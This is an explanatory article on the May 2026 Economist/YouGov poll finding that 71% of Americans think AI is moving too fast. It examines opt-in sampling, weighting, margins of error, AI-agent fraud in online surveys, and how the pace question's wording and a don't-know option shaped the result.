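# The May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast

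## What the May 2026 poll asked and found

In May 2026, 71% of American adults said that artificial intelligence (AI) was moving too fast, 27% said it was moving at the right pace, and 2% said it was moving too slowly. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult US citizens between May 9 and May 11 for its weekly poll with *The Economist*. The May poll included three other published questions about AI. Most people said AI was unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone. About half were very or somewhat worried about jobs their families depend on, and pessimists about AI's long-term effect on society outnumbered optimists by two to one.

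### The survey

*The Economist*, a weekly news magazine based in London, and YouGov, an online polling firm founded in Britain, jointly conduct polls of Americans. The magazine sponsors the surveys and YouGov does the interviewing. They publish a new poll almost every week and repeat many questions, which lets YouGov track opinion over time. In February 2026, for example, YouGov (2026) repeated two questions from the previous September, on AI's effect on the economy and on the number of jobs, and found no significant change. The four questions in the May poll were different from these two.

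AI was a small part of the May questionnaire, taking up questions 28 to 31 of the 63 published. Those questions came between one on affirmative action and one on whether voting gives people a voice in government. Much of the rest concerned Donald Trump, the war with Iran, immigration, the drawing of electoral districts, the economy and the respondents' own backgrounds. Because the survey was not mainly about AI, people with strong feelings on the subject had no special reason to take it. YouGov also asked people to pick their most important issue from a list of fifteen, which did not include AI. Inflation came first with 31%.

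YouGov aimed to represent US citizens aged 18 and over, so "Americans" here excludes residents without citizenship. It drew respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. YouGov estimates the margin of error for the whole sample at plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Sampling chance would keep a result within that margin 19 times in 20, so the range for the 71% is 67.5% to 74.5%.

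### The four AI questions

| Question | Answers, in percent |
|---|---|
| 28. Pace of AI | 71 too fast; 27 right pace; 2 too slowly |
| 29. Economic gains that benefit everyone | 8 very likely; 28 somewhat likely; 24 slightly unlikely; 39 very unlikely |
| 30. AI replacing jobs the family depends on | 25 very worried; 26 somewhat worried; 25 slightly worried; 24 not worried at all |
| 31. Long-term impact on society | 25 optimistic; 51 pessimistic; 24 not sure |

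Question 28 was "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" It measured whether people thought AI was advancing too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. The answers were unusually lopsided for a political question, with about 35 people saying "too fast" for every one who said "too slowly". Thinking that AI is advancing too fast is not quite the same as wanting it to slow down.

Question 29 was "How likely do you think it is that AI will create economic gains that ..." The word "everyone" sets a high bar, since someone who expects AI to make most people richer and a few people poorer could reasonably answer "very unlikely." The answer scale is also a little uneven. The milder positive answer was "somewhat likely," while the milder negative answer was "slightly unlikely," which implies less conviction. This may have moved a few wavering respondents across the middle, but it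 cannot explain why 39% chose the strongest negative answer and only 8% chose the strongest positive one.

In question 30, YouGov asked, "How worried are you about AI replacing jobs that you and your family depend ..." About a quarter of respondents chose each answer: very worried, somewhat worried, slightly worried or not worried at all. That is the fairest short description of the result, because other summaries depend on how the answers are grouped. The very worried and somewhat worried together make up a bare majority of 51%, and adding the slightly worried raises the total to 76%. If the slightly worried are instead grouped with those who are not worried at all, the country looks evenly divided.

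The last and broadest of the four questions asked whether respondents were, overall, "optimistic or pessimistic" about "the long-term impact of AI on society." It was the only one printed with a "not sure" option, which 24% chose. Pessimists made up 51% of respondents, or two in three of those who chose a side. A different 51%, from another pollster, has often been attributed to this poll.

YouGov published no questions about whether AI was advancing faster than people had expected, who would win or lose from it, or what the government should do about it. YouGov says it left two survey questions unreported, but doesn't say what they were about.

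### Toplines, crosstabs and a missing percentage point

The figures in the table above are all toplines, which are results for the whole sample. A crosstab shows results by group, such as party or age. On the pace question, for example, YouGov reports that 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those aged 65 and over chose "too fast," compared with 71% overall. Crosstab figures are less certain than toplines because each group is only part of the sample.

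Both kinds of table round to whole percentages, which do not always add up. For example, in its article on the May poll's AI results, YouGov says that 64% of Americans think it slightly or very unlikely that everyone will gain. The newsletter version, YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026), gives 63%.

Rounding probably explains why the article gives 64% for the two doubtful answers combined and the newsletter gives 63%. The published table lists those answers at 24% and 39%, which add up to 63%, but all four answers to the question add up to only 99%, which suggests that rounding removed a point. If the exact shares were, for example, 8.2%, 28.1%, 24.4% and 39.3%, each would round down, but the last two would total 63.7%, which rounds to 64%. If rounding is the cause, the article's figure is the better estimate, though readers can check only the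 newsletter's figure against the published table.

Rounding can also make a printed total smaller than the sum of its parts. In the same toplines, 20% of Americans strongly approve of Trump's work as president and 17% somewhat approve, but the printed total is 36%. Exact shares of 19.6% and 16.7% would produce these figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in the toplines of its own AI survey that combined figures may differ from the sum of their parts.

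In YouGov's (2026) overview of the week's results, 74% of Americans call partisan gerrymandering (drawing districts to favor one party) a major problem, but the May poll's toplines give 73%. This is the share for a single answer, so the mismatch can't come from adding rounded shares. Perhaps the exact share was close to 73.5% and someone rounded it twice. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error and too small to support an argument about public opinion.

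### How familiar AI was in the spring of 2026

Most Americans had tried AI by the time of the May poll, but far fewer used it regularly. In the mid-February edition of the same survey (YouGov, 2026), 23% of adult citizens said they regularly used AI and 40% said they had used it, but not regularly. Another 19% had only seen others use it, and 12% had neither used it nor seen it used. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 citizens from the same panel five weeks before the May poll, 21% used AI tools at least daily, 39% at least weekly, and 31% never.

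Other pollsters asked about AI use in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that 49% of the 5,119 adults it surveyed in February used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24% used them daily. The share of users was 33% in 2024, but Pew has since changed the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of adults in March had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. In a February Gallup survey, half of employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 13% used it daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). Those figures were 52% and 15% by the second quarter, when the May poll was taken, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

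Estimates of regular use depend on how the question is worded. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports a May survey by Edison Research in which 65% of Americans used AI weekly, far above YouGov's 39% in April. Edison tracks named products such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and brand names may remind people of uses that a general question about "AI tools" does not. The month between the surveys is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

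Estimates of how many people had never used AI at all are closer together. In YouGov's April survey, 31% had never used it, and in Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% volunteered that they never had. So somewhere between a quarter and a third of the public was judging the speed of a technology it knew only from other people and the news. People can reasonably object to AI's pace without using it, but these nonusers' answers to the pace question are little evidence of how well the products work.

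In the Pew study, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 96% of respondents knew at least a little about AI. About half had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. Asked what technology the words "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. YouGov's question about the pace of AI, as published, doesn't define AI, so each respondent used their own definition.

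### Why AI was in the news

Jobs were one reason. In the Gallup survey, 18% of employees thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their own job within five years. At organizations of 10,000 people or more that had adopted AI, slightly more employees reported staff cuts (33%) than expansion (30%). At organizations of that size without AI, employees reported expansion considerably more often than cuts. Kemp does not show that AI caused the difference, but he suggests that because large employers have so many workers, what happens inside them may shape how the public sees AI's effect on jobs.

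Data centers, the large buildings of computer servers that run AI, had meanwhile made AI a local dispute. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer supported building them, while more than a dozen municipalities and counties passed moratoria. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes that dispute and the "new rash of polls" that came with the season's AI news. Quinnipiac's March questionnaire already went beyond jobs and data centers to cover AI in schools, medicine, political advertising and the choice of military targets.

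In the follow-up poll of May 29 – June 1, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed with statements adapted from an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV, without telling them the source. The most popular statement, with 83% agreeing, was that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

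## How 1,549 answers became a figure for all Americans

YouGov selected respondents from a pool of volunteers, rather than at random from the population, so that the group resembled adult citizens on a number of known traits. It then counted some answers more heavily than others to correct for the remaining differences. The 71% therefore depends on this statistical adjustment as well as on what people answered. YouGov publishes enough detail for readers to check much of its arithmetic.

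### From volunteers to a sample

Anyone can join the panel and earn points to exchange for cash or gift cards, but YouGov chooses which members to invite to each survey. According to YouGov's *Reality Report* (2026), the company's account of its own quality controls, a member who accepts an invitation is sent to the open survey where people like them are most needed. So nobody got into the May poll by clicking on a link about AI, which avoids the self-selection that makes reader polls on news sites unreliable. But people still choose whether to join the panel, and those who never would are missing from every YouGov poll.

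YouGov drew a random sample of records from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau household survey. It made separate draws by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration so that each group got its proper share. These records form a target sample, a list of the kinds of people the poll should include. YouGov never interviews the people in the records.

In YouGov's (2026) general description of its method, a computer fills the list by finding the most similar available panelist for each person in the target sample. It measures how far each panelist is from that person on each trait, gives more important traits more weight, and adds up the distances. The panelist with the smallest total becomes the stand-in. If the panel has too many graduates, for example, matching leaves out the surplus.

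Matching works only if, among people who share the traits used for matching, those who join the panel and those who don't would give the same answers on average. YouGov calls this assumption "ignorability" and considers it plausible in most cases because the company matches on so many variables. Nobody can test it with the poll's own data, because the people who stayed out of the panel gave no answers.

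YouGov also assumes that the panel contains somebody like everyone in the target sample. Its own example of where this fails is computer use, which it can't match on because every panelist has some experience of computers. Adults who stay offline may well have distinct views on AI, and matching can't add them to the sample.

The age of the 2019 census data matters less. The population has grown older since then, but the share answering "too fast" differed by only 15 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Moving 2% of the population from one group to the other would therefore shift the 71% figure by 0.3 points.

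YouGov reports that 1,953 people started the questionnaire and 181 gave up partway. It then deleted about one in eleven of the completed interviews, 22 because the respondent finished in under five minutes, 5 because of a failed attention check and 135 because of unspecified problems with data quality. That leaves 1,610, which the method note gives as the number behind the results, but the poll reports on 1,549. YouGov does not account for the other 61. Perhaps they were not citizens, or perhaps they were left over after matching. If all 61 had been included with average weights and none had answered "too fast," the 71% figure would have been 68%.

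### What weighting repairs

Matching makes the sample roughly representative, and weighting adjusts for the remaining differences. YouGov weighted the May poll by gender, age, race, education, region, party identification, current voter registration, and whether and how people voted in 2020 and 2024.

Of the 1,549 respondents, 1,410 (91%) were registered to vote, but weighting reduces their share to 74% in the published results. The 139 unregistered respondents therefore represent about a quarter of adult citizens, and each counts, on average, about three and a half times as much as a registered respondent. Weights across the whole sample range from 0.052 to 6.612, so a respondent with the largest weight counts 127 times as much as one with the smallest.

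Many pollsters once weighted by demographics alone. Writing for YouGov in 2016, the political scientist Douglas Rivers argued that this no longer works, because people who take surveys are unusually interested in politics. Even after demographic corrections, he wrote, turnout among respondents in phone and internet samples is often close to 90%. Weighting by past vote and registration as well makes respondents who are less interested in politics count for more.

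Weighting by party identification needs more caution, since people change parties and forcing today's sample to fit an old target would hide the change. YouGov instead takes the answer each panelist gave around November 8, 2024, and weights those answers to the party balance of that time, 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. Respondents could still give a different answer in the May poll, in which 29% called themselves Democrats and 31% Republicans.

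Weighting can't change which unregistered people answered the poll. If those who join panels follow the news more closely than other unregistered people, weighting them heavily makes their untypical answers count for more. Enns and Marshall (2026) describe the same problem with education in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*. When the less educated people who respond are unusually interested in politics, weighting them up makes the whole sample look even more interested.

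### Working out the margin of error

For a simple random sample, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people. The 1.96 is for the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,549 people, the margin is widest for an answer near 50%, at ±2.5 points.

YouGov published a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the formula for a simple random sample of 1,549 people gives, because YouGov weighted the answers. When a few people count heavily, the result depends more on their answers and is as uncertain as one from a smaller sample. The design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance, is approximately 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation when the average weight is 1. YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.989, so the design effect is about 1.978. Dividing 1,549 by 1.978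 gives an effective sample of about 783 people, and the formula gives a margin of 3.5 points for a sample of that size.

| | Margin for a result near 50% | Margin for a result of 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,549 people drawn at random, all counted equally | ±2.5 | ±2.3 |
| 1,549 people with the May poll's weights (worth about 783) | ±3.5 | ±3.2 |

The margin of error shrinks as a result moves away from 50%, so the margin for the 71% result is about ±3.2 points, slightly smaller than the poll's headline margin. That gives a range of 67.8% to 74.2%.

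Surveys of randomly recruited panels, not just volunteer ones, can also have a design effect near 2. The research organization NORC at the University of Chicago runs a probability panel, whose members it selects at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* gives a design effect of 1.81 and a margin of error of ±3.9 percentage points for one survey of 1,144 panel members.

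The margin-of-error formula measures chance variation in a random sample, so it applies to a randomly recruited panel but not to an opt-in panel, whose members choose to join. Interviewing more panelists shrinks the margin but doesn't remove any bias from who joins. Suppose that people who join panels are five points warier of AI than otherwise identical people who don't. A poll of 150,000 panelists would have a margin of error well under one point but would still be five points off.

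For this reason, some pollsters object to printing a margin at all. Three days after the May poll closed, Langer (2026), whose firm conducts polls, reminded a conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that the association had called such a margin for an opt-in sample "misleading." ABC News goes further, and its polling standards rule out reporting wholly opt-in internet samples. YouGov conceded in an older statement of its method, hosted by HuffPost, that it may not fully correct for an unrepresentative panel, particularly on traits it neither matches nor weights on. The ±3.5 margin is therefore best read as a minimum.

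### How far off opt-in panels have been

Researchers measure bias by asking panelists about things for which the government has good figures. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a large test of this kind. In June and July 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six samples of about 5,000, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources. It weighted all six the same way and compared them with official data on 28 subjects, such as voting, health, work and family. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. For adults under 30, the average opt-in error was 11.2 points.

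The errors varied widely by subject. Pew Research Center's fuller account, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, reports that the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points and the share on Social Security by 15. They were accurate on how people had voted in 2020, and more accurate on turnout than the three probability panels, which each overstated the share who voted by 8 or 9 points.

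Pew traced much of the error in opt-in samples to "bogus respondents" who answer yes to almost anything. About 8% of respondents in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the probability panels. The question about AI's pace has no "yes" option, so the largest errors Pew found are a poor guide to how far off its result might be.

Pew also did not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether YouGov was one of them. Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey firm Verasight, object that two of the three opt-in samples came partly or wholly from marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources, and that all three relied on simple quotas. The objection is fair in YouGov's case, because YouGov mostly uses its own panel and matches and weights respondents on many more characteristics. In an earlier Pew comparison, from 2016, one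 of the nine opt-in samples was YouGov's, as Pew later told the company. That sample consistently did better than the other eight and better than Pew's own probability panel.

Probability panels also have weaknesses. In the week after the May poll, The Associated Press and NORC interviewed 1,117 adults from NORC's panel. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), about 25% of the households sampled had joined the panel and 26% of the members selected completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 6.6%. Enns and Marshall, who also count the people who leave a panel over time, put the rate for rigorous probability surveys at 1.6% to 3.4%. When so few of the people drawn at random take part, the results depend on adjustment too. Enns and Marshall note that all 81 probability-based polls in a set of 355 on the 2020 presidential race overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote.

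Almost everyone in this dispute sells surveys. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), who work for NORC, argue against Verasight in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*. They say changes in recruitment and AI-driven fraud have made opt-in samples newly unreliable.

YouGov points to its election record, including the 2024 British general election, in which it projected 92% of seats correctly. But it made that projection with a statistical model of each district, a different method from the May poll's. Weighting by past vote also helps more with elections, because past vote predicts the next vote well but is a poor guide to opinion on AI's pace, on which Democrats and Republicans were only nine points apart. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues, 2018) quotes a task force of the pollsters' association,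 which found that opt-in samples had often done well on elections but that the evidence elsewhere was "less clear." There is no official count of people who think AI is moving too fast, so the nearest thing to a benchmark is what probability panels found when they asked about AI.

### Are AI programs answering the surveys?

A newer worry is that some respondents are not people. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that took online surveys, gave coherent answers and passed the usual checks. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in close national polls before the 2024 election, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

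Westwood had shown that a program could do this, and others then tried to find out how often it happens. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as automated. On every other platform the figure was 1% or less, and the flagged answers looked more like those of older scripted bots than of modern AI. Careless or dishonest humans did several times more damage to the data than bots did, and panels that recruit their own members, as YouGov does, had the fewest such people.

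The survey company Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* and found higher rates. They first gave a survey to several AI agents and, to see how often real humans fail, to 211 people in person. Five of their twelve tests distinguished humans from agents well. Only 2.4% of the humans failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures probably came from people who pasted text or looked things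 up. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

YouGov was not among the seven, so the only estimate of its rate is the company's own. YouGov says it measured 0.6% fraud on its own panel and as much as 16% elsewhere in a November 2025 comparison of 12 panel providers, which it designed and ran itself. Its defenses include checks on each member's device and location, software that looks for AI-written text, and a review of suspicious accounts before it pays them. It asks for government identification only from accounts it considers risky. CloudResearch, which runs a competing panel, requires identification and a matching selfie from everyone.

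An AI agent needs an account with a believable history before it can reach a survey on a managed panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has shown an agent doing this repeatedly without detection. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They also distinguish such agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, which is common when a survey asks for free text. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on an open question. The published questions in the May poll had fixed answers, so respondents had little reason to ask a chatbot for help.

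### What it would take to erase the majority

The 71% would have to be more than 21 points too high for "too fast" to be a minority view. Sampling chance alone can't produce an error that large, because 21 points is more than six times the margin of error.

Fake respondents can't realistically explain the majority either. Westwood's 10 to 52 fake responses could reverse a nearly tied race, but 71% is far from a tie. For the real respondents to be evenly split, about 650 of the 1,549 answers, or 42%, would have to be fake, and all of them would have to be "too fast." Even Mechanical Turk's 41% would fall just short. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents who failed their tests were more tolerant of using AI to fill in surveys, so AI-written answers might make the public look friendlier to AI than it is.

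The results also limit how many people could have been clicking at random. People who choose at random among three answers pick each about a third of the time. Only 2% of the May sample chose "too slowly," so random clickers can hardly have made up more than 6% or 7% of it, and removing them would raise the share for "too fast." People who always click the first answer would inflate that share if "too fast" came first on their screens, as it does in the published table. If 8% of the sample did that, the figure among everyone else would be about 68%.

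Bias in who joins the panel is the most plausible source of an error big enough to erase the majority, but it would have to be very large. An error of 16 points, the largest average error Pew found (on food stamps), would still leave 55%. For the true figure to be 50%, people on the panel would have to differ by 21 points from people of the same age, education, race, region and voting history who are not on it. That is wider than the gap between adults under 30 and adults over 65. Missing the offline population would not produce an error that large. If 5% of adults were out of reach and none of them thought AI was moving too fast, the true figure would be about 67%.

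The direction of any bias is uncertain. People who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans, which would make 71% too low, or they may read more alarming news about it, which would make the figure too high. People who had never used AI were slightly more common in YouGov's April survey than in Quinnipiac's March poll, so there is no sign that YouGov's panel has too many AI enthusiasts.

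If the poll were off by about six points, the average error Pew found in opt-in samples, the true share would be 65% or 77%. Either would still be a majority, but the exact number is uncertain, so "about seven in ten" is a fair reading of the May poll. A gap of three or four points between it and another company's poll could easily come from differences between their panels.

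## How the wording of the pace question shaped the answer

YouGov began asking Americans about AI's pace again eighteen days after the May poll closed, and 65% said it was too fast, down from 71%. The drop is not evidence that opinion changed, because YouGov had reworded the question and added a "Don't know" answer. In the follow-up poll, 12% chose that answer, and the combined share choosing the other three fell by the same 12 points.

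### Two wordings, three weeks apart

| | May poll | Follow-up poll |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" |
| Too fast / too quickly | 71% | 65% |
| Right pace / about the right pace | 27% | 22% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 1% |
| Don't know | not offered | 12% |
| Adult citizens in the sample | 1,549 | 1,604 |

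Sampling error is unlikely to explain a six-point gap. At these levels each result has a margin of error of a little over three points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(3.2² + 3.3²), or about 4.6 points. This alone does not show that opinion changed.

The other answers suggest that people had not grown more relaxed about AI. If they had, some of those who left "too fast" should have moved to "right pace," but that answer also fell, by five points, and "too slowly" fell by one. Among people who didn't choose "Don't know," 74% (65 of 88 points) said "too quickly." That is three points higher than in May but within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that opinion hardened either. In its article on the follow-up poll, YouGov says only that the May result came from "a similar question" and claims no trend.

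A third poll strengthens the case. On July 25–27, YouGov (2026) used the same answer labels as in the follow-up poll and got 63% for "too quickly," 24% for "about the right pace" and 2% for "too slowly," leaving about 11% with no opinion. The share saying AI is moving too fast had fallen six points in three weeks when the answer options changed, then fell two points in eight weeks when they stayed the same. Among people with an opinion, the July split was 71%, 27% and 2%, identical to May's. The exact match is partly luck, but the July split shows no softening of opinion since May.

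### Why this was not an experiment

Several things changed between the May poll and the follow-up. The May question named none of the answers, while the follow-up question named the two extremes and left the middle option to the list of answers below. "About the right pace" is also a looser standard than "at the right pace," so a few more people might accept it. In May, the pace question was the first on AI. In the follow-up, it came right after a question about whether AI could think and reason better or worse than humans, which 43% had answered with "worse." The respondents were also different people, answering after three more weeks of news. Each of these changes could have moved the result by a point or two in either direction, and some may have cancelled each other out.

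Separating them takes a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns people in one sample to different versions of a question at the same time. If the versions run in separate surveys at different times, events in the news can interfere with the comparison, as YouGov explains in an account of its own experiments in Britain.

One of those experiments concerned the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty on which most Britons have no strong view. A third of the sample saw a statement that Britain should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out of the country," and 38% agreed. Another third saw a statement that Britain should remain so that everyone would have legal protection of their rights, and 21% disagreed. When YouGov asked the rest neutrally whether to withdraw or stay, 20% chose to withdraw.

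The 18-point effect, which would change the AI result substantially, came from giving people a reason for one side and asking them to agree. Neither pace question did either of these things. In a second experiment, on helping Ukraine, YouGov changed only the format. Between 22% and 24% agreed that the government was doing too little, compared with 17% who said so when they could choose among "too little," "too much" and "about the right amount." Both pace questions used that more neutral kind of format.

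Testing the two AI wordings against each other would take more people than one weekly poll provides. If the May sample were split between them, each half would have an effective size of about 390 people after weighting. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 6.4 points, which is larger than the gap the test would need to explain. Pooling three weeks of samples would bring that margin below four points.

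### What a don't-know option does

Survey researchers have run such tests for decades, with results much like YouGov's. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, asked half its respondents whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. It asked the other half the same question but added the option of saying they didn't have enough information. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser analyzed that experiment in their standard 1981 book on question wording. The survey repeated the experiment in 1982, and Schuman and Scott compared the two rounds in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988).

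| Percent | 1974, plain | 1974, with the added ending | 1982, plain | 1982, with the added ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 78 | 60 | 86 | 76 |
| Too harshly or about right | 15 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Don't know | 7 | 29 | 4 | 14 |
| Not harshly enough, among those with an opinion | 84 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

The added ending cut the share answering "not harshly enough" by 18 points in 1974 and 10 in 1982, but it made almost no difference among people with an opinion. Americans became markedly harsher on criminals between those years, with the share rising 8 points on the plain question and 16 on the longer one. But if a pollster had asked the plain question in 1974 and the longer one in 1982, the result would have slipped from 78% to 76%, and a newspaper could have reported that Americans were going easier on criminals. Schuman and Scott concluded that either version would have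 shown the trend if the pollster had used it in both years.

Those respondents were talking to an interviewer, but Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a similar experiment online, with 4,810 Americans from an opt-in panel and eight policy questions. Half the respondents could choose "don't know." The rest could only answer or skip, and they skipped 10 times out of 19,240. When "don't know" was offered, the share giving no opinion rose to 15%, and average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance of opinion shifted by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

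The share of people who answered "don't know" varied by subject. It was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on capital gains tax, and 6% to 13% on the other issues, which included abortion and the minimum wage. The 12% on the pace of AI is similar to the share on issues that most people can readily answer. The don't-know option also turned a majority into a minority on three of the eight questions, but it did not do so for AI.

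Elkjær and Wlezien found that a don't-know option matters most for people who know little about politics. Those who got at most one of five factual questions right were about twice as likely to use it as those who got four or five right, and on some issues offering it moved their measured opinions by 5 to 10 points. A don't-know option can therefore change the apparent gap between groups. Between the May poll and the follow-up, "too fast" fell from 69% to 59% among Independents but only from 68% to 66% among Republicans. In the follow-up, however, 22% of Independents chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace," compared with 6% of Republicans. Among those who chose one of the two, 76% of Independents and 70% of Republicans said "too quickly."

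### Who were the 12%?

Some respondents probably had no view. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes tests in which interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion anyway, but the figure dropped to 10% or less when the interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer. In the May poll, 24% chose "not sure" when asked about AI's long-term impact, a hint that many respondents were unsure about AI.

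Other people may have had opinions that didn't fit the answer options. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* (Wetzelhütter, 2020) repeats an older list of reasons besides ignorance for choosing "don't know," including mixed feelings, trouble understanding the question and a wish to save effort. Someone who has thought carefully about AI and believes it is advancing too fast in warfare but too slowly in medicine might still pick "Don't know."

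Many survey organizations leave out the "don't know" option because research from around 1990 suggested that it lets people with real opinions avoid the effort of stating them. Elkjær and Wlezien think this happens, but they also found that people who had the option and didn't use it felt surer of their answers, as one would expect if "don't know" also removes guesses.

In May, only 2% of respondents chose "too slowly," which is too few for people without an opinion to have picked answers at random. They seem to have avoided that answer and split between "too fast" and "right pace."

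"Right pace" may have drawn more than its share of respondents with no opinion. Pew Research Center ran an experiment on confidence in world leaders, offering half its American respondents the answer "Never heard of this person." For Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, that option cut "some confidence" by 14 points and "not too much confidence" by 17, while "a lot" and "none" barely changed. In Australia, the share rating Chinese universities "average" fell from 47% to 33% when Pew added "Not sure." Mild answers apparently attract people who have no opinion, a possibility that *Middle alternatives revisited* examines for "neither/nor" options. The AI figures fit this pattern. "Right pace" lost nearly a fifth of its support between the two polls and "too fast" lost about a twelfth, though with samples this size the difference could be chance.

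The 65% figure is the safer estimate of the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, because it leaves out some people who made up an answer on the spot when they had to give one. The 71% figure shows which way people lean when they have to choose. The two figures are not interchangeable in a trend.

### Middle answers and the order of questions

A middle answer can change results as much as a don't-know option. Kalton and Schuman report that explicitly offering one raised the share of neutral responses by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. Researchers disagree about where those people come from. In the series with the smaller effects, they came proportionately from both sides, leaving the balance unchanged, but in two of the three comparable experiments in the other series they did not. YouGov offered a middle answer each time it asked about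 AI's pace, so the option can't explain the fall from 71% to 65%. Leaving it out of another poll would matter a great deal, because the quarter of the public content with the pace would have to choose between "too fast" and "too slowly".

The order of the answers usually matters less. Kalton and Schuman put the advantage of being listed first at around two points in one set of tests. YouGov's published tables list "too fast" or "too quickly" first in both polls.

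Earlier questions can have a larger effect, especially when a broad question follows a narrower one. In a British survey that Kalton and Schuman describe, 34% of people said driving standards had fallen, but only 27% said so when interviewers had first asked them about young drivers. Perhaps they took the second question to be about all other drivers. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a more general explanation. They argue that people rarely have a finished opinion and instead answer from whatever thoughts come to mind at that moment, which depend partly on the questionnaire.

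An earlier question could sway a judgment as broad as whether AI is moving too fast. In the May poll, YouGov listed the pace question before those on economic gains and jobs, so if respondents saw them in that order, they judged the pace before the survey brought up layoffs. Putting the jobs question first might well have pushed the 71% higher. The effect of the follow-up poll's question about machine reasoning is harder to guess. Respondents who decided that AI thinks worse than people do could find its progress less alarming or its rapid spread more reckless.

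### Strong opinions are not immune

Pollsters long assumed that wording mainly sways people who don't care much about an issue. If that were so, strong feelings about AI would make answers to the pace question somewhat less sensitive to its wording. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) tested the assumption with 27 experiments in national telephone surveys from 1974 to 1984. Interviewers gave random halves of each sample different versions of a question, then asked how strongly people felt, how certain they were or how much the issue mattered to their vote.

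Across a series of tests, strength of opinion did not reliably predict whose answers the wording would affect. In the first test of question order, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if they had just considered a case of serious defects in the baby. The order shifted answers by 28 points among people who found abortion a hard issue and by 10 among those certain of their views. In three repeats, the shifts for the same two groups were 18 and 15 points, 12 and 8, and 22 and 25.

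Later work partly restored the old view. In *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects* (1998), Lavine, Huff and colleagues measured the strength of each person's attitudes in several ways three weeks before the test, and found significantly larger context effects among people with weak attitudes. A single follow-up question may be too crude to identify these people. Under either finding, a pollster can't assume that a public worried about AI will give the same answer however the question is asked.

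### Too fast for what?

Even if the 71% figure were stable, we wouldn't know what people meant by "too fast." The phrase implies a comparison with something slower, and the May question didn't specify one. A teacher may think schools can't keep up with chatbots that write essays. Someone else may want laws or more safety testing first, worry about layoffs, or be tired of learning new software. Some people who chose "too fast" would be satisfied only if AI slowed down, but faster action by Congress or schools would be enough for others.

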